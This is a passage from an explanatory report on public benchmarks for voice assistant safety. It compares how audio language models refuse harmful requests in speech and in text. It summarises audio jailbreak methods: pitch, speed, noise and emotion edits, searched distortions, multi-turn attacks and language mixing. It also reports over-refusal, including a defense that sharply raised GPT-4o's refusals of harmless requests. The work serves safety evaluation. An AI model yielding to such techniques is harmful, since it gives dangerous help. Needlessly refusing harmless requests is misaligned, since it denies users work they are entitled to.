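Before the wide release, a researcher could make a rough public check of whether a voice assistant refused plain harmful requests, but could not repeat most of what OpenAI had done. The material was also ready in time for Gemini Live's launch on August 13, when a subscriber with an Android phone could have played the Beihang recordings to it and counted the refusals. VoiceBench and other independent tests made that kind of comparison easier months later.

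## What did the first independent tests after the launches find?

Two academic groups published spoken safety tests in October 2024, less than six weeks after the wide release of Advanced Voice Mode. The commercial models they tested refused nearly all plain harmful requests in speech. Several open models, which anyone can download and run, answered many harmful spoken requests even though they refused most of the same requests when typed. Neither group tested Advanced Voice Mode or Gemini Live.

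### VoiceBench

*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) is a general test for voice assistants, and most of its questions test knowledge or the ability to follow instructions. Its safety section uses all 520 requests in AdvBench, the list from which the Beihang team had picked 40. Chen, Yue and colleagues used GPT‑4o to turn symbols and abbreviations into speakable words, recorded the requests with Google's text-to-speech software and checked the recordings by hand. The average request takes just under five seconds to say.

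A program searches each written reply for stock refusal phrases, such as an apology followed by "I cannot". Anyone can repeat this exactly, though it counts an off-topic reply as a failure to refuse. Most systems got each request both as text and as speech:

| System | Design | Refused in text | Refused in speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper + GPT‑4o | Pipeline | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Whisper + Llama 3.1 8B | Pipeline | 96.5% | 98.1% |
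| GPT‑4o‑Audio | Audio language model | Not tested | 98.7% |
| DiVA | Audio language model | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Audio language model | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Mini-Omni2 | Audio language model | 92.9% | 57.5% |
| Moshi | Audio language model | Not tested | 44.2% |
| Mini-Omni | Audio language model | 86.3% | 37.1% |
| VITA | Audio language model | 95.2% | 26.7% |
| LLaMA-Omni | Audio language model | 98.5% | 11.3% |

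GPT‑4o‑Audio is a version of GPT‑4o that accepts recordings from developers' programs. According to the project's code page, *VoiceBench* (2024) added it to the leaderboard on November 12, six weeks after OpenAI first let developers send speech to GPT‑4o. GPT‑4o‑Audio failed to refuse 7 of the 520 AdvBench requests, and the pipeline that combined GPT‑4o with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, failed to refuse 9. Taking in sound directly therefore made no visible difference to how GPT‑4o handled plain requests. OpenAI had reached the same conclusion from its own tests in August, and outsiders now had some evidence they could check. That evidence was fairly weak because AdvBench had been public since 2023 and its requests are blunt.

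LLaMA-Omni is the clearest example of what can go wrong. It has the same speech encoder (the part that processes sound) and the same original text model as the cheaper pipeline, but it refused only 59 of the spoken requests, while the pipeline refused 510. LLaMA-Omni refused 512 of the requests when they were typed, so the loss of refusals for speech seems to come from how its developers connected the two parts.

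Some of these replies may have been confused rather than harmful. LLaMA-Omni and VITA did little better than guessing on spoken multiple-choice questions. But DiVA also did little better than guessing, yet it refused 98.3% of the harmful requests. The multiple-choice recordings are also four or five times as long as the harmful ones, so a model could fail to follow them and still understand the harmful requests.

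DiVA's training is a more likely explanation for its result. Its developers used distillation, training it to imitate a text model's answers. If the text model refuses a request, DiVA learns to refuse it too. But comparing two models with different training histories isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

Moshi's 44.2% is hard to interpret without a text score. The model answered only about 16% of spoken factual questions correctly, so it may also have misunderstood many of the harmful requests.

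VoiceBench includes tests with background noise, echoes and lost pieces of audio, but only with harmless questions. The team could have tested the 520 harmful requests under the same conditions but didn't, so VoiceBench did not check OpenAI's "anecdotal evidence" about noise.

Still, VoiceBench was a big improvement on the two sets that researchers had played to ChatGPT by hand. Chen and colleagues released the data and code, giving outsiders hundreds of fixed recordings and an exact scoring rule. For plain requests, VoiceBench was a public counterpart to OpenAI's main scored audio test. It did not measure over-refusal, because its scores for ordinary questions mix refusals with wrong answers, as Amazon's helpfulness score does.

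### VoiceBench in 2026

Developers soon adopted VoiceBench. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) lists the AdvBench refusal rate separately, at 99.4% for the new open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The main audio comparison in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives only overall VoiceBench scores, 93.1 for the larger Qwen model and 88.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An overall score can hide a serious safety problem. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) published the journal version in April. It keeps the 520 requests and the scoring rule, but safety is now one of eight equally weighted tasks, so a model whose refusal rate fell from 100% to 60% would lose only five points overall.

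Researchers also use the safety part to check whether new training has damaged a model. In *HEAR Who Said What*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni to keep track of who is speaking. The original model failed to refuse 3 of the 520 requests, and the retrained one failed to refuse 19. A version trained by a different method failed to refuse 54, though its answers to ordinary questions had also become much worse. The test can still detect this kind of decline, even though it can barely rank good models against each other when their scores are this close to 100%.

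### The Monash study

On October 31, 2024, a team at Monash University in Australia posted a study that looked much more alarming. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, took 350 harmful questions in seven categories from a set made for testing image jailbreaks. They converted the questions to speech with Google's software and tried each one five times on five models. The three input conditions were:

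- **Text:** the typed question alone.
- **Text with an instruction:** the typed question plus a short typed request for a detailed answer.
- **Speech with an instruction:** a recording of the question plus much the same typed request.

Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to flag unsafe content, judged the replies. The team warns that it sometimes flags harmless ones, so the true rates may be slightly lower. These are the shares of questions that got a harmful answer at least once in five attempts, averaged over three runs:

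| Model | Text | Text with an instruction | Speech with an instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Audio | 19.7% | 44.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.0% | 28.5% | 56.7% |
| SALMONN-7B | 32.8% | 63.9% | 67.3% |
| SALMONN-13B | 45.4% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

For Qwen2-Audio, the rate rose from 21.0% in text to 56.7% in speech, but the typed instruction accounts for part of that rise. When the text condition also included the instruction, the rate still roughly doubled, from 28.5% to 56.7%.

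In an appendix, the team reports a fourth condition for this model, in which they played the recordings without any typed instruction. The rate was 25.4%, and with 350 questions, the difference between that and 21.0% could be chance. Speech alone and the instruction alone each had little effect on Qwen2-Audio, but together they had a large one. Somebody talking to a phone sends only speech, but the app's developer may add typed instructions, so the combination could still matter in real products.

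The study's most prominent figure is an average attack success rate of 69.1% for the four open models in speech. This average combines two different problems. The Qwen models refused most of the typed questions but answered many of the same questions in speech. The SALMONN models build on Vicuna, a text model without safety training, so they refused few questions even in text. When the instruction was included in both conditions, their attack success rates were only three to five points higher in speech than in text.

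Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a harmful answer to about 6 of the 350 spoken questions, even with five attempts at each. The team thinks the safety filter in Google's API partly explains this result. The team also designed a jailbreak specifically for speech, which got at least one harmful answer from the model on 70.7% of a separate list of 50 questions.

### Meaningless noise

In another experiment, the Monash team typed the harmful questions and attached a few seconds of silence or random noise. The sound contained no information, so it should not have affected a robust model's answers. For Qwen-Audio, the attack success rate rose by as much as 32.6 percentage points, from 19.7% without sound to about 52%. Random noise affected all four open models, while silence had a clear effect only on the two Qwen models. The team did not run this experiment on Gemini.

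Yang and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' internal states, the lists of numbers that a model computes from its input before it replies. When they plotted these states in two dimensions, adding a meaningless sound to a question moved it to a different region, where they suggest the model's safety training is less reliable. In a related plot for Qwen-Audio, harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when typed but a single mixed group when spoken. This fits the higher attack success rate in speech, but it isn't proof, because reducing thousands of numbers to two can create false gaps between groups or hide real ones.

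The experiment is partly relevant to OpenAI's warning about noise. It shows that irrelevant sound can weaken a model's refusals. But it used typed questions, so it doesn't show what happens when noise makes speech harder to hear, which is the usual problem for someone using a voice assistant in a car.

### Two scores for the same model

Qwen2-Audio looks safe in VoiceBench and unsafe in the Monash study. Most of the difference comes from how the two teams asked and counted:

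| Test of Qwen2-Audio in speech | Failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| Monash, with the typed instruction, any of five attempts | 56.7% |
| Monash, with the typed instruction, average per attempt | 28.1% |
| Monash, recording alone, average per attempt | 10.1% |
| VoiceBench, recording alone, one reply per request | 3.3% |

The last two rows still use different questions and different definitions of failure, and either difference could explain the remaining gap. Of the Monash figures, 10.1% comes closest to estimating how often the model would give a harmful answer to someone who asked one of these questions aloud, once. The 56.7% figure is more useful for judging what a persistent person who controls the typed input could get.

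### Access to the data and the products

The Monash team shares its code and data only on request, after reviewing a form that states the applicant's affiliation and purpose. This makes misuse harder, but it also means the study did not add a public test set. As with Amazon's recordings, other outsiders could make only an approximate copy.

Both studies tested models through code, so they don't show how the consumer apps behaved. An app can add its own instructions and filters, and it has to handle live conversation. GPT‑4o‑Audio could therefore have been safer or less safe than Advanced Voice Mode. The connection between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini Live is even weaker. If Gemini Live transcribed its users' speech in 2024, the model's results for text may reflect the app's behavior better than those for recordings.

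### Did the gap between text and speech last?

Newer models were mostly no less likely to refuse plain harmful requests in speech than in text. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same harmful requests in both forms. The open models, which included Qwen3-Omni and Kimi-Audio, all refused more than 91% of them, with little difference between text and speech. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused more of the English requests in clean audio (92.1%) than in text (82.5%).

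Newer training methods may be part of the reason. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes a stage in which the model answers a typed question and then learns to give the same answer to the spoken version. Alibaba's stated aim was better answers, and the report doesn't mention refusals when describing this stage. But if the training questions included harmful ones, the method would have carried refusals over to speech, much as distillation may have done for DiVA.

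The direction of the gap also varies between models. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared the toxicity of replies to the same prompts given as speech and as text. Microsoft's Phi‑4 tended to give more toxic replies to speech, while Qwen2 gave more toxic replies to text. The differences were small and concerned toxic language rather than help with harmful requests, but they are a reason not to treat the Monash figures as a general rule about speech.

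Jailbreaks remained effective in both text and speech. In tests by Wang and colleagues, jailbreaks spread over several turns pushed the refusal rate for text below 15% for most models. They were somewhat less effective in speech, because the models more often gave a short refusal.

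## How are the dedicated audio jailbreak benchmarks built, and what do they show?

Researchers posted four large public test sets for audio safety between January and May 2025, roughly four to eight months after the wide release of Advanced Voice Mode. To test safety, VoiceBench had used only plain harmful requests. The new sets add jailbreaks, recordings with edited sound and tests for other kinds of harm. GPT‑4o's audio model did better than most open models on them, but the margin depends on how each team counted failures.

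The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* sorts audio jailbreak benchmarks into two types. Text-converted benchmarks convert existing written jailbreaks to speech, to test whether refusals learned from text carry over to speech. Audio-native benchmarks change the sound, for example the pitch, speed or emotion of the voice. The survey lists AJailBench under both types because it includes a set of each type.

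### Jailbreak-AudioBench

A group led by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) posted the first version of *Jailbreak-AudioBench* in January 2025. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, published the paper later that year. The benchmark compares a plain recording of a harmful question with 20 edited versions of it. The words stay the same, so a consistent difference in the answers should come from the sound.

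*Jailbreak-AudioBench* uses 4,700 questions from four existing lists. According to the paper, 2,000 came from RedTeam-2K, 1,680 from MM-SafetyBench, 500 from SafeBench and 250 from AdvBench, but these add up to only 4,430. The 250 is probably a mistake, because using all 520 AdvBench requests would give exactly 4,700. The other three lists, which supplied almost nine in ten of the questions, come from research on models that accept images rather than research on speech.

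GPT‑4o and human reviewers divided the questions into 2,497 explicit ones and 2,203 implicit ones, which are less openly harmful. Google's text-to-speech software read them out. The edits change the emphasis, speed, intonation or pitch, add background noise or emotional sounds such as laughter, or imitate celebrities. The benchmark has almost 160,000 recordings, including extra sets for testing defenses and combinations of edits.

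Each model got one attempt at each recording. A reply counted as harmful if Llama Guard 3 flagged it and it was more than 50 words long. The length rule keeps out brief acknowledgments, though it also lets a short harmful answer pass as safe. The table gives the attack success rate on explicit questions for eight of the ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team added on its *Jailbreak-AudioBench* project page:

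| Model | Plain recording | Lowest rate with any one edit | Highest rate with any one edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | 3.8% | 52.8% |
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | 8.4% | 59.9% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 18.2% | 10.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | 9.1% | 17.9% |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | 0.5% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.0% |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| GPT‑4o‑Audio | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

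The two SALMONN models' rates of harmful answers changed the most, in both directions. Qwen2-Audio gave fewer harmful answers with 19 of the 20 edits than with none, but this may not show robustness, because some edits may have made the questions harder to understand. SpeechGPT's rate fell to 0.5% when the team raised the pitch a lot, but a failure to understand the question would produce the same result. Unlike Amazon's test, Jailbreak-AudioBench has no separate label for irrelevant answers, so it counts confused replies as safe.

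Background noise barely increased the number of harmful answers from GPT‑4o‑Audio, although OpenAI reported "anecdotal evidence" that GPT‑4o became less safe in noisy conditions. To save money, the team used smaller sets of 262 explicit and 237 implicit questions. Three kinds of noise added at most two harmful answers on the explicit set and four on the implicit one. These results don't contradict OpenAI's warning, because the team sent finished recordings to the developer version of the model, while the warning also covered echoes and interruptions.

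The most alarming numbers come from combining edits. The team made 32 combinations for each of the 262 questions and counted a success if any of them worked:

| Model | One plain recording | Any of 32 edited recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.6% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 13.3% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 49.4% |
| GPT‑4o‑Audio | 0.7% | 8.4% |

The right-hand column allows 32 attempts and the left-hand column allows one. If each attempt with the plain recording had an independent 8.1% chance of jailbreaking Gemini, 32 attempts would succeed for about 93% of questions. The same calculation gives about 21% for GPT‑4o‑Audio. Real attempts at the same question aren't independent, so plain repetition would achieve less than that. The 32-attempt results are a fair estimate of what a persistent person could achieve, but they don't isolate the effect of sound editing, which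 may be much smaller than the table suggests. Measuring that effect would require playing the plain recording 32 times as well.

As a simple defense, the team also placed a spoken reminder to refuse harmful requests before each question. This lowered the attack success rate for every model tested, though many harmful answers remained.

Outsiders can download the recordings and the editing tools. Running everything is expensive. The team used about 9,200 GPU hours and spent $1,000 on access to closed models. All the speech is synthetic, and the project page invites volunteers to record the questions in their own voices.

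### AJailBench

*Audio Jailbreak*, posted in May 2025 by a group led by researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, introduced AJailBench. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published a revised version at its July 2026 conference. The basic set contains 1,495 spoken jailbreaks in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, such as fraud, malware and privacy. People wrote some of the texts and shared them in research papers or on sites such as Reddit, and software generated the rest. All the texts had already worked on ChatGPT, so a high failure rate is much less surprising here than on VoiceBench.

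The team scored the replies in two main ways. For the attack success rate, a program looked for stock refusal phrases and counted every reply without one as a success. GPT‑4o separately judged whether the reply violated the policy, and rated from 1 to 5 how relevant it was to the prompt. These are the averages for speech:

| Model | No refusal phrase | Policy violation | Relevance (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
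| SALMONN | 13.7% | 57.7% | 1.5 |
| GPT‑4o | 19.0% | 35.0% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.8% | 77.3% | 3.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 55.2% | 66.4% | 2.8 |
| DiVA | 75.2% | 58.0% | 2.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 85.2% | 74.7% | 2.8 |
| SpeechGPT | 94.5% | 84.9% | 2.2 |

SALMONN's results don't justify the team's description of it as extremely strict. It looks like the safest model in the first column, but GPT‑4o classified more than half of its replies as policy violations. At least 44% of its replies must therefore have contained a refusal phrase and still been classified as violations. SALMONN may have apologized and then answered anyway, or GPT‑4o may have flagged too many replies. The case for calling it strict is weaker still because its replies were the least relevant of all and the same model family did badly in the Monash study.

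Gemini ranks third safest in the first column but second least safe in the other. It also gave the most relevant replies, so it probably understood the questions better than the other assistants did. The two columns lead to opposite conclusions about which assistant gives the most harmful help.

Jailbreaks made DiVA much less likely to refuse. It refused 98.3% of VoiceBench's plain requests but produced a refusal phrase for only about a quarter of AJailBench's recordings. Both scores are based on refusal phrases, so the scoring is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

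The team also gave written versions of the jailbreaks to four of the systems, or to the text models behind them. It concluded that safety was highly consistent between text and speech. The numbers are less tidy:

| Model | No refusal phrase, text | No refusal phrase, speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT‑4o | 31.7% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 64.8% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.2% | 54.8% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 67.7% | 85.2% |

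Three of the systems refused more often in speech. They might have been more cautious, but the text-to-speech software also spelled out garbled words, which probably made some jailbreaks less effective. LLaMA-Omni refused less often in speech, as it had in VoiceBench, where the gap was far larger.

### AJailBench's distorted recordings

A second set, AJailBench-APT+, contains distorted versions of the recordings. A program searched for distortions that made refusals less likely, within limits the team set by checking whether the recordings kept their meaning. People also listened to the results to make sure they were intelligible.

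According to the abstract of *Audio Jailbreak*, small distortions can significantly reduce the safety of leading models. The results for the five models in this comparison only partly support that:

| Model | No refusal phrase: original | Distorted | Policy violation: original | Distorted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALMONN | 35.6% | 43.3% | 57.7% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1% | 52.6% | 66.4% | 53.7% |
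| DiVA | 58.0% | 67.4% | 58.0% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1% | 73.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| GPT‑4o | 23.5% | 31.4% | 35.0% | 24.9% |

All five models refused less often when the sound was distorted, but GPT‑4o also flagged fewer policy violations in their replies, and every model's replies became less relevant. The simplest explanation is that the models misunderstood the question more often and gave answers that were neither refusals nor harmful. The search was for distortions that produced replies unlike refusals, and the attack success rate counts replies without refusal phrases, so that rate was almost certain to rise.

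The rates for the original recordings also differ from those in the main results. SALMONN used no refusal phrase 13.7% of the time in the main results and 35.6% here, although its policy score is the same in both. It is therefore safer to compare numbers within one of these tables than between them.

AJailBench's recordings and distortion tool are both public. Like Jailbreak-AudioBench, it has no harmless requests, so it can't measure over-refusal.

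### JALMBench

*JALMBench*, also led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), dates from May 23, 2025. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another machine learning conference, published it in 2026. The team selected 246 harmful questions from existing written lists and converted them to speech. The published version expands them into about 245,000 recordings and covers 12 models, eight types of jailbreak and five defenses, with GPT‑4o as the judge.

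That is about 1,000 recordings for every question. The collection is useful for comparing jailbreaks or voices because the underlying request stays the same. But it covers fewer kinds of harm than its size suggests, and extra voices won't reveal a model's weakness on a topic that none of the 246 questions covers. Jailbreak-AudioBench has fewer recordings but 19 times as many questions.

JALMBench's most useful result for voice assistants is that harmful questions succeeded more often as speech (21.5% of the time, on average) than as text (17.0%). Safety training in text therefore carried over to speech, but not completely. The average gap of 4.5 points could come from small gaps in all 12 models, or from a 54-point gap in one model and none in the others.

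The team found that how well refusals carry over depends on how a model combines sound with text. SpeechGPT converts speech into a sequence of discrete units, which the language model handles much as it handles pieces of words. Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN have an encoder that turns sound into lists of numbers and passes them to the language model. BLSP connects a speech encoder to a language model through a small adapter, which its developers train while leaving the encoder unchanged.

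These choices could affect safety in at least two ways. First, the language model learned to refuse from typed examples, so a spoken request must produce a similar enough internal state to trigger the same refusal. An adapter trained only to convey the words may not achieve that. Second, developers may retrain the language model itself on a large amount of speech, and if that training contains few refusals, the model can lose some of what it learned about refusing. LLaMA-Omni's loss of refusals in VoiceBench fits either explanation.

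The 12 models also differ in size, training data and the text model they started from. JALMBench therefore offers good evidence that designs differ in how well they preserve refusals, but weaker evidence that any one design is the cause. A cleaner experiment would connect the same text model to speech in several ways, using the same training data each time.

### AudioTrust

Safety is one of six subjects in *AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), along with fairness, hallucination, privacy, robustness and authentication, which here means telling a real speaker from an impostor. The benchmark dates from May 2025, like AJailBench and JALMBench, and has more than 4,420 recordings across 26 subtasks. The team tested 14 models, nine of them open, and made the benchmark and its testing platform public. Automated judges scored most of the answers, and human experts agreed with them more than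 97% of the time.

The safety part tests whether emotional or persuasive speech gets a model to comply with harmful requests, and whether callers can talk their way past an identity check. Closed models resisted better overall but were still sensitive to highly emotional speech. Open models were much easier to manipulate and often gave unsafe answers in high-stakes settings such as healthcare. Closed models mostly refused requests for help with illegal activity, while some open models gave risky advice during longer spoken conversations.

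Multi-turn conversations are a useful addition, since people rarely ask a voice assistant just one question. AudioTrust also includes harms that a refusal test would miss. For example, an assistant could refuse every request for help with fraud but still accept a cloned voice as real, or guess a caller's background from their accent.

For its fairness test, for example, Li and colleagues made 840 synthetic recordings, each about 20 seconds long, and compared how models treated different speakers in scenarios such as hiring and loan applications. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal treatment, the average score was 0.33 for stereotypes and 0.26 for decisions. GPT‑4o‑Audio scored 0.93 for stereotypes and 0.26 for decisions. This can be consistent with OpenAI's earlier finding that GPT‑4o's refusals didn't vary with the speaker's voice, because a model may refuse everyone's harmful requests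 equally and still judge loan applicants by how they sound.

The robustness part adds noise, echoes and overlapping voices. Most open models did much worse on their tasks under these conditions, while the main closed models were less affected. This part measures whether a model can still do its tasks when the audio is poor, not whether it still refuses harmful requests.

The abstract describes the recordings as coming from real-world scenarios, including emergency calls. In the fairness test, at least, only the situations are real-world, because GPT‑4o wrote the texts and text-to-speech software read them aloud.

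### How the four compare

| | Jailbreak-AudioBench | AJailBench | JALMBench | AudioTrust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First posted | January 2025 | May 2025 | May 2025 | May 2025 |
| Written material | 4,700 harmful questions | 1,495 jailbreak texts | 246 harmful questions | Scenarios in six subjects |
| Recordings | Almost 160,000 | 1,495, plus distorted versions | About 245,000 | More than 4,420 |
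| Models tested | 10, including one added later | 7 | 12 | 14 |
| Main judge | Llama Guard 3 and a length rule | Refusal phrases, and GPT‑4o | GPT‑4o | Automated, with human checks |
| Best suited to | Effects of sound edits | Resistance to known text jailbreaks | Comparing jailbreaks and defenses | Harms other than failed refusals |

All four benchmarks contain far more than the 30 or 40 basic questions that outsiders could play to ChatGPT before the launches. Each has fixed recordings and automated scoring, so they come close to meeting the conditions for a public, reusable test set. Whether a company may use one to test a commercial product depends on its license, and possibly on the licenses of the older question lists it includes.

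The benchmarks' main weakness is that three of the four, like OpenAI's own audio test, start from requests written to be typed rather than spoken. Only AudioTrust makes much effort to include requests that are harmful because of who is speaking or how they speak. Later studies have looked at accent, emotion and language in more detail.

### Who was first?

*Audio Jailbreak* calls AJailBench the first benchmark specifically designed to evaluate jailbreaks of audio language models, and the ACL version still made that claim in July 2026. The JALMBench team also claims a first. Li and colleagues describe AudioTrust as the first framework for large-scale, systematic testing of trustworthiness focused on audio-specific risks. Jailbreak-AudioBench's team claims to have the most comprehensive benchmark, rather than the first.

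The broadest version of AJailBench's claim is hard to defend, because Shen's team and the Beihang group had published spoken jailbreaks a year earlier. *Audio Jailbreak* cites both but dismisses them as naive because they mostly converted written jailbreaks to speech and tested them by hand. AJailBench's basic set also consists of converted written jailbreaks, though it is much larger and a program scores it. The paper compares AJailBench with three other studies but leaves out VoiceBench, which had been public since October 2024.

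The paper also makes the narrower claim that its benchmark is the first open-source one for automated and systematic testing of jailbreaks in these models. This is more reasonable, because VoiceBench contained no jailbreaks and the test sets from Shen's and Ying's teams were not automated.

Jailbreak-AudioBench is the main rival to AJailBench, but its date is unclear. The paper first appeared in January 2025, but the published benchmark tests R1-AQA, a model from March 2025, so the full benchmark must have come later. *Audio Jailbreak* lists a 2025 study by Xiao and colleagues with 520 questions, edits of tone and speed, and no public data. That was probably the January version of Jailbreak-AudioBench, since one of its lead authors is named Xiao. If so, AJailBench may have been the first of the two that outsiders could download, although Jailbreak-AudioBench, the bigger project, started earlier.

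Three of the four benchmarks appeared in the same month, so their order matters little. None existed when OpenAI and Google launched their assistants. The earliest, the January paper, came almost six months after the first subscribers got Advanced Voice Mode.

### Reuse by other researchers

*AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues), a September 2026 study from National Taiwan University, reused two of the four benchmarks. It used 1,490 recordings from AJailBench and 946 from JALMBench, along with 1,364 from SACRED-Bench, a public set of harmful requests hidden in conversations between several speakers. One of the six open models it tested, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, is newer than both AJailBench and JALMBench. Outside researchers could not have reused OpenAI's audio questions this way because the company has not published them.

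The team first looked for the point at which a successful jailbreak defeats a model. It trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states and found that these could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even when the model answered the harmful request. The tendency to refuse stayed close to zero. This complicates the idea that refusals fail in speech because a model doesn't recognize the harm. However, the team calls its measures proxies, acknowledging that a classifier's ability to find information about harm doesn't prove that the model uses it.

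AEGIS, the team's defense, is a small addition to the model that estimates the risk partway through processing and strengthens refusal if the risk is high. The results depend on whether the training data included recordings from the benchmark used for the test:

| Condition | Average unsafe answers |
| --- | --- |
| No defense | 17.9% |
| Trained without the tested benchmark | 2.6% |
| Trained with other recordings from the tested benchmark | 0.4% |

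The middle row is the better estimate of how AEGIS would handle an unfamiliar attack. The difference between 2.6% and 0.4% shows how much training on a public test set can artificially improve a model's score on it. The team could measure this because it had three separate sets and could hold one back each time.

When training included the tested benchmark, refusals of harmless requests rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Gemma's rate rose from 10.8% to 21.2%, and that of Voxtral Small, an open model from the French company Mistral, rose from 3.2% to 10.9%. The average increase is not negligible, although Liao and colleagues call it marginal. To measure it, they had to make their own spoken version of XSTest, a written set of harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake.

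Using several benchmarks also prevented a misleading conclusion about another defense, which was to transcribe the speech before the model answered. These are the shares of unsafe answers for Qwen2-Audio:

| Benchmark | Sound | Transcript |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AJailBench | 12.6% | 12.2% |
| JALMBench | 16.7% | 31.1% |
| SACRED-Bench | 42.5% | 3.2% |

Transcription almost eliminated the failures on SACRED-Bench's multi-speaker audio, made no difference to AJailBench's spoken jailbreaks and nearly doubled the failures on JALMBench. Qwen2-Audio may have misheard many of the JALMBench recordings and understood the requests better from transcripts. A team deciding whether to turn the model into a pipeline voice assistant would therefore have reached opposite conclusions from SACRED-Bench alone and JALMBench alone.

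The scores from the reused recordings are not comparable with the original ones. Liao and colleagues report 12.6% for Qwen2-Audio on AJailBench, while *Audio Jailbreak* reports 55.2% for the same model on almost the same set of recordings. Most of the difference is probably due to how they counted successful jailbreaks. Liao and colleagues counted answers that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe, whereas *Audio Jailbreak* counted answers without a refusal phrase.

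## Do the tests cover accent, emotion, language and interruption?

Newer public tests cover several languages, some accents and a range of emotions, but they mostly use synthetic speech and test one feature at a time. A few also include several speakers, long conversations or requests to use tools. Interruption is the largest gap, because testers cannot interrupt a model by sending it one finished recording and waiting for the reply.

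### Mixed languages

People who speak more than one language often switch between them within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested whether audio language models still refuse harmful requests spoken this way. They started from JailbreakBench, a public list of 100 harmful written requests and 100 matching harmless ones. They translated the English originals into German, Spanish, French and Italian, then mixed the five languages in pairs. Each request therefore has 15 versions, five in a single language and ten mixed. Native speakers checked the translations and the synthetic recordings.

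GPT‑4.1 sorted the replies into refusals, harmful answers and "deflections", which are off-topic replies that neither refuse nor help. The table gives the attack success rate:

| Model | One language | English and another | Two languages other than English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3n | 4.6% | 3.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.2% | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| GPT‑4o | 6.8% | 7.8% | 16.8% |
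| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.6% | 24.0% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 24.2% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
| SALMONN | 24.8% | 19.5% | 10.7% |
| Voxtral Small | 46.8% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Average | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% |

The team concludes that code-switching weakens safety in all the models. The table doesn't support that for mixtures with English, where the average barely changed and three of the nine models gave fewer harmful answers. Mixtures without English did weaken safety, though SALMONN alone gave fewer harmful answers to them.

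Part of that effect may come from leaving out English rather than mixing languages. The one-language column includes English, where the models usually did best. If no model had given a harmful answer in English, the average for the other four languages would be 20.5%. The true average must lie between 16.4% and 20.5%, so mixing added between 0.4 and 4.5 percentage points. The effect is clearer for some of the safer models. By the same reasoning, GPT‑4o's rate in the other four languages was at most 8.5%, and mixing two of them raised it to 16.8%.

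### Unsafe or just confused?

A model that mishears a sentence that mixes languages might fail to refuse because it hasn't understood the request. Ceccatelli and colleagues used the harmless requests to check this. The share that the models carried out fell from 70.9% in one language to 55.7% in mixtures without English, and deflections rose from 4.6% to 16.7%, so the models clearly understood less. But the number of harmful answers rose, and confusion alone should have lowered it, since a model can't give detailed help with a request it hasn't understood.

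This is a good argument, and few audio tests provide the data to support it. But it depends on telling harmful answers from deflections, which was the hardest distinction to make. Two people labeled 180 replies and disagreed on 24, 21 of them over whether the reply was harmful or a deflection. The judge also agreed with them least on language mixtures without English (76.7%, compared with 87.8% for single languages).

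Confusion also explains more of the lost refusals than is apparent from the headline rates. The average refusal rate fell by about 12 points between the first and last columns of the table. Deflections account for about seven of those points and harmful answers for fewer than five. A model may also have followed most of a request but missed the word that made it harmful.

Voxtral is the clearest case of a model that understood the requests and still answered harmful ones. In language mixtures without English, it correctly handled 68.5% of the harmless requests and gave harmful answers to about half of the harmful ones.

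The harmless requests also showed a drawback of a simple defense, which was to instruct the models to work out the speaker's intent before answering. Gemma 4's average attack success rate across all 15 versions fell from 29.2% to 7.7%. GPT‑4o's fell only from 11.1% to 9.7%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from about 11% to 89%. A test without harmless requests would have shown GPT‑4o's small improvement but not the rise in refusals.

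Anyone can download SpeechJBB's code and recordings. The team deliberately used only clean speech in five European languages that native speakers could check, so the recordings have no regional accents, hesitations or background noise.

### Single languages and accents

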